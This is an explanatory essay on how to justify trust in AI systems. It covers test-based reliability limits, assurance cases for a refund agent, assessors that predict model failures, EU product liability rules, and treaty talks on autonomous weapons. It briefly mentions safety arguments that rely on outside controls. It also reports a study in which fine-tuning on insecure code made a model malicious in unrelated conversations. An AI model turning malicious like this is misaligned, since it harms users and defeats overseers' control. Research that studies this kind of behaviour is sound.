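In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their earlier work and found its main message still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but this shifted the doubt to whether the test itself was reliable. If there is a 1% chance that the test software can't detect a certain kind of failure, even a trillion clean tests can't justify much more than 99% confidence that such failures are rare. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, though many readers had assumed they did. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone can feasibly collect.

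According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for systems at its most demanding safety level, but also notes that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate very high reliability. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) is more hopeful. It shows that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require the measurement, and a company that does only what the standard requires may miss a chance to reduce risk.

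### Assurance cases

When tests can't provide the necessary number, developers have to combine test results with other evidence. They often do this in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Under a traditional standard, developers follow prescribed practices, but good practice alone doesn't guarantee a safe system. In an assurance case, they have to show that the resulting system is safe.

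AMLAS, which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, is a widely used method for arguing that a machine learning system is safe. It divides the argument into six stages: the scope of the case, the safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification of the trained model, and its deployment. Each stage has its own claims and evidence. For example, developers have to argue that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough for the intended use.

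In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapted the idea to the most capable AI systems. They describe four arguments a developer could make: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would prevent one, the system is trustworthy although it could cause one, or credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. Only the first two can work without a good forecast of what the system would choose to do, so they are the natural choice for a system that nobody can predict well. However, the first argument becomes harder to make as systems improve.

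A short assurance case for the refund agent might contain five claims.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| No refund exceeds $200 | A review of the payment software | Another way to pay customers, such as gift cards |
| The breach rate in tests is below 0.1% | 3,000 tests without a breach | Testers who overlook breaches |
| The tests resemble real requests | A comparison with last month's requests | A new trick that spreads among customers |
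| The shop is using the version it tested | A digital fingerprint of the model's files | A supplier that changes the model without notice |
| The shop will notice if another claim becomes false | Secret checks of 5% of approved refunds | Slow or careless checks |

Writing the case down makes it easier to see how much depends on things other than the tests and how doubts add up. If the evaluator is 95% confident in each of the five claims, the chance that all five are true could be as low as 75%. The evaluator can reduce this problem by making some claims back up others. For example, if the third or fourth claim fails, the cap and the secret checks still limit the loss.

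A company's record of safe models is weaker evidence that its next model will be safe than it may seem. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all *n* of its past uses, and nothing else is known about it, the chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A developer whose last ten models were all safe could therefore claim a 92% chance that the next one will be. Even this assumes that the new model is no harder to make safe than the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini also find that combining such a record with long failure-free tests increases confidence, but not dramatically.

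### Preferring failures that people can anticipate

An alternative is to choose systems partly for how well people can predict when the systems will fail. Zhou, Casares and colleagues argue in *Predictable artificial intelligence* that this predictability should take priority over performance. They don't ask for forecasts of everything a system does. A passenger in a self-driving car, for example, needs to know whether the car will arrive safely, but not each turn and braking point in advance.

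In one thought experiment, six self-driving systems each complete 62.5% of journeys successfully. One fails on winding roads and another in fog, so their passengers can check the route or the weather and stay at home if necessary. Two more fail on certain combinations of bends and fog. No simple rule captures when the last two fail. Although all six have the same success rate, passengers can use only the first four with much confidence.

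Their formal measure has the same structure as an unpredictability claim. It is the lowest error that any predictor within a given budget can reach when predicting whether the system succeeds. The predictor, which they call an assessor, is usually a separate and much smaller program trained on records of the system's past successes and failures.

In one study, an assessor estimated the chance that versions of the language model GPT-3 would succeed at tidying up data. The researchers rejected every task for which the estimate was below 1%. The table applies the reported percentages to 1,000 tasks.

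| | All tasks | Rejected | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model succeeds | 552 | 8 | 544 |
| Model fails | 448 | 206 | 242 |
| Share of successes | 55% | 4% | 69% |

The assessor removed almost half of the failures and hardly any successes. The models' own estimates of their chances of success were slightly more accurate, but getting them required running the models on every task, including those they then rejected.

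Whether predictable failures are worth a lower average accuracy depends on the cost of mistakes and the cost of avoiding them. Suppose a shop can choose between two refund agents. The first is right 95% of the time, but nobody can tell when it will be wrong. The second is right 90% of the time and fails only on requests that involve two or more orders, which make up 10% of the total, so the shop can send those to its staff. If a mistake costs $100 and a staff decision costs $5, then for every 1,000 requests the first agent costs $5,000 in mistakes and the second costs $500 in staff time. If a staff decision cost $60, the second agent would cost $6,000, and the first would be the better choice.

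Predictability has no value by itself. Zhou and colleagues note that a system that always gives the wrong answer is perfectly predictable. The measure can also easily mislead, as their own example shows. They consider a program that sends each complaint to one of five departments at random, and put its predictability at 20%, the same as its accuracy. But they define predictability as how often the best forecaster can tell whether the program will be right, which would make it 80%, because a forecaster who always predicts a mistake is correct that often.

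An assessor can also fail when conditions change, though perhaps less badly than feared. Assessors that used the demands of each question to predict the success of 15 language models gave a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong in 84% of comparisons. On unfamiliar kinds of task, this fell only to 81%, but the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual success rates doubled, from 1.1 to 2.2 percentage points. An error of that size is small when choosing which model to use, but very large for a system that is allowed to fail only once in a million cases.

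The shop therefore still needs to test the kind of requests that its assessor lets through. If the assessor sends 20% of requests to staff, the agent handles the other 8,000 a month. If 3,000 tests on requests like these show no breach, the expected loss from the agent's requests is below about $1,600 a month.

People without such a tool judge AI systems poorly. Zhou and colleagues describe experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which one mistake on an apparently easy question made people distrust an AI system, and one success on a hard question made them trust it too much. Participants tended to give the system every task or none. A human supervisor is therefore a weak safeguard without a way to know which cases to check.

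### Who has to prove that nobody could have known

When a system harms someone, a court may have to decide whether anyone could have foreseen the harm, and the answer can depend on who has to prove it. In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) used cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education to show how hard it can be for a victim to prove a case. Even if the manufacturer hands over its documents, training data and logs, an expert may be unable to establish that the system was defective or that a defect caused the damage. They recommended making it easier for victims to prove their claims.

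*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) does this in part. It covers products, including software, first marketed or put into service from 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable for damage from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. In judging this, courts must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product and how any ability to keep learning affects it.

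If an AI assistant sold to households deletes a family's photographs, the family can claim under the directive, which covers the destruction of data that people don't use professionally. A company could not claim if an AI tool deleted its production database, and neither could the shop with its refund agent, because the directive excludes professional data and only natural persons can claim.

The family normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But a court must presume the defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. It must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if the family shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. A system that is hard to understand can therefore make the family's case easier. The manufacturer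 can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The manufacturer can still escape liability through the development risk defence. It has to prove that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This is an unpredictability claim whose predictor class includes every method available to science, not just those the manufacturer knew or used. Ruling in 1997 on the similar defence in the earlier 1985 directive, the European Court of Justice held that the most advanced knowledge counts, as long as it was accessible at the time.

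The manufacturer has to show that nobody could discover that the assistant was defective. It doesn't have to show that nobody could forecast when the assistant would delete which photographs, which is closer to what people usually mean when they call AI unpredictable. If the assistant deletes files by mistake in one task out of 10,000, a test of 30,000 tasks has a 95% chance of revealing the defect. The defence would then probably fail, even if every deletion came as a surprise.

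Rice's theorem would not help the manufacturer either, because it does not show that this particular defect was impossible to find. A documented search that missed the defect would be more relevant, especially if it had found most of the faults planted to test it. The defence is most plausible for a kind of fault that nobody had yet thought of. Before early 2025, a company that fine-tuned a model on insecure code might have argued that no one knew this could make the model malicious in unrelated conversations. Now that Betley, Evans and colleagues have published their result, that argument would be very hard to make.

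For software, the relevant time may last for years. The directive refers to both the moment of sale and the period in which the product remains within the manufacturer's control, which includes any time when the manufacturer can still supply updates. A company therefore probably could not rely on ignorance that ended while it could still repair the product. Under a separate rule, it also cannot escape liability by proving that a defect arose after the sale if the cause was software or a missing safety update under its control.

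The availability of the defence will vary between member states. They may keep existing laws that exclude it if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. They may also exclude it for further categories of product if doing so is proportionate and in the public interest. In June 2026 Hungary was the only country to have adopted a national law implementing the directive, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. On 4 December Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not yet published a draft.

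The directive does not cover AI claims that depend on someone's carelessness. These remain mostly a matter for national law because the Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive in 2025, as Micallef Grimaud (2026) explains in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*. In the UK, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to extend the country's strict product liability rules to software and AI. The Law Commission's final report is expected in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

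### Unpredictable weapons

For weapons, compensation after the event is a poor substitute for prevention. In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended a legally binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain (ICRC, *Autonomous weapons*). One of its main reasons is that such weapons have indiscriminate effects. The ICRC would strictly regulate the autonomous weapons that remained legal.

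Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. In a position paper, ICRC (2026) explains that sensors and a general description of the target trigger each strike, so the user cannot know beforehand who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where. If that alone made a weapon unpredictable, the proposed ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons would cover all of them and leave none to regulate. The ban must therefore depend on whether users can make broader predictions, such as what kind of object the weapon will attack. The crew of a missile defence system may not know which object it will hit next, but they may know that it fires only at fast objects approaching their ship. No one can predict even that much about a weapon that searches a city for people who resemble fighters.

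The word "sufficiently" doesn't specify the required accuracy, so a treaty would have to. The treaty would also have to specify who makes the prediction, because a designer with the weapon's code and a laboratory may be able to forecast effects that the soldier deciding whether to use it in the field can't. Such a ban would be more practical if states had to show that a weapon's effects are predictable before using it. Otherwise, the weapon's opponents would have to prove that no method of prediction could work, which they couldn't do for most weapons.

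It is uncertain whether countries will adopt a binding rule. They discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts had prepared elements of a possible agreement, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had also proposed negotiations. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement.

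The countries agreed to work on a possible accord for another two years, without committing to make it binding. News reports describe the agreement differently. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story, describes a softened agreement to extend discussions, while ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) says the countries agreed to open formal negotiations. ABC Color names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents of a binding result. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity.
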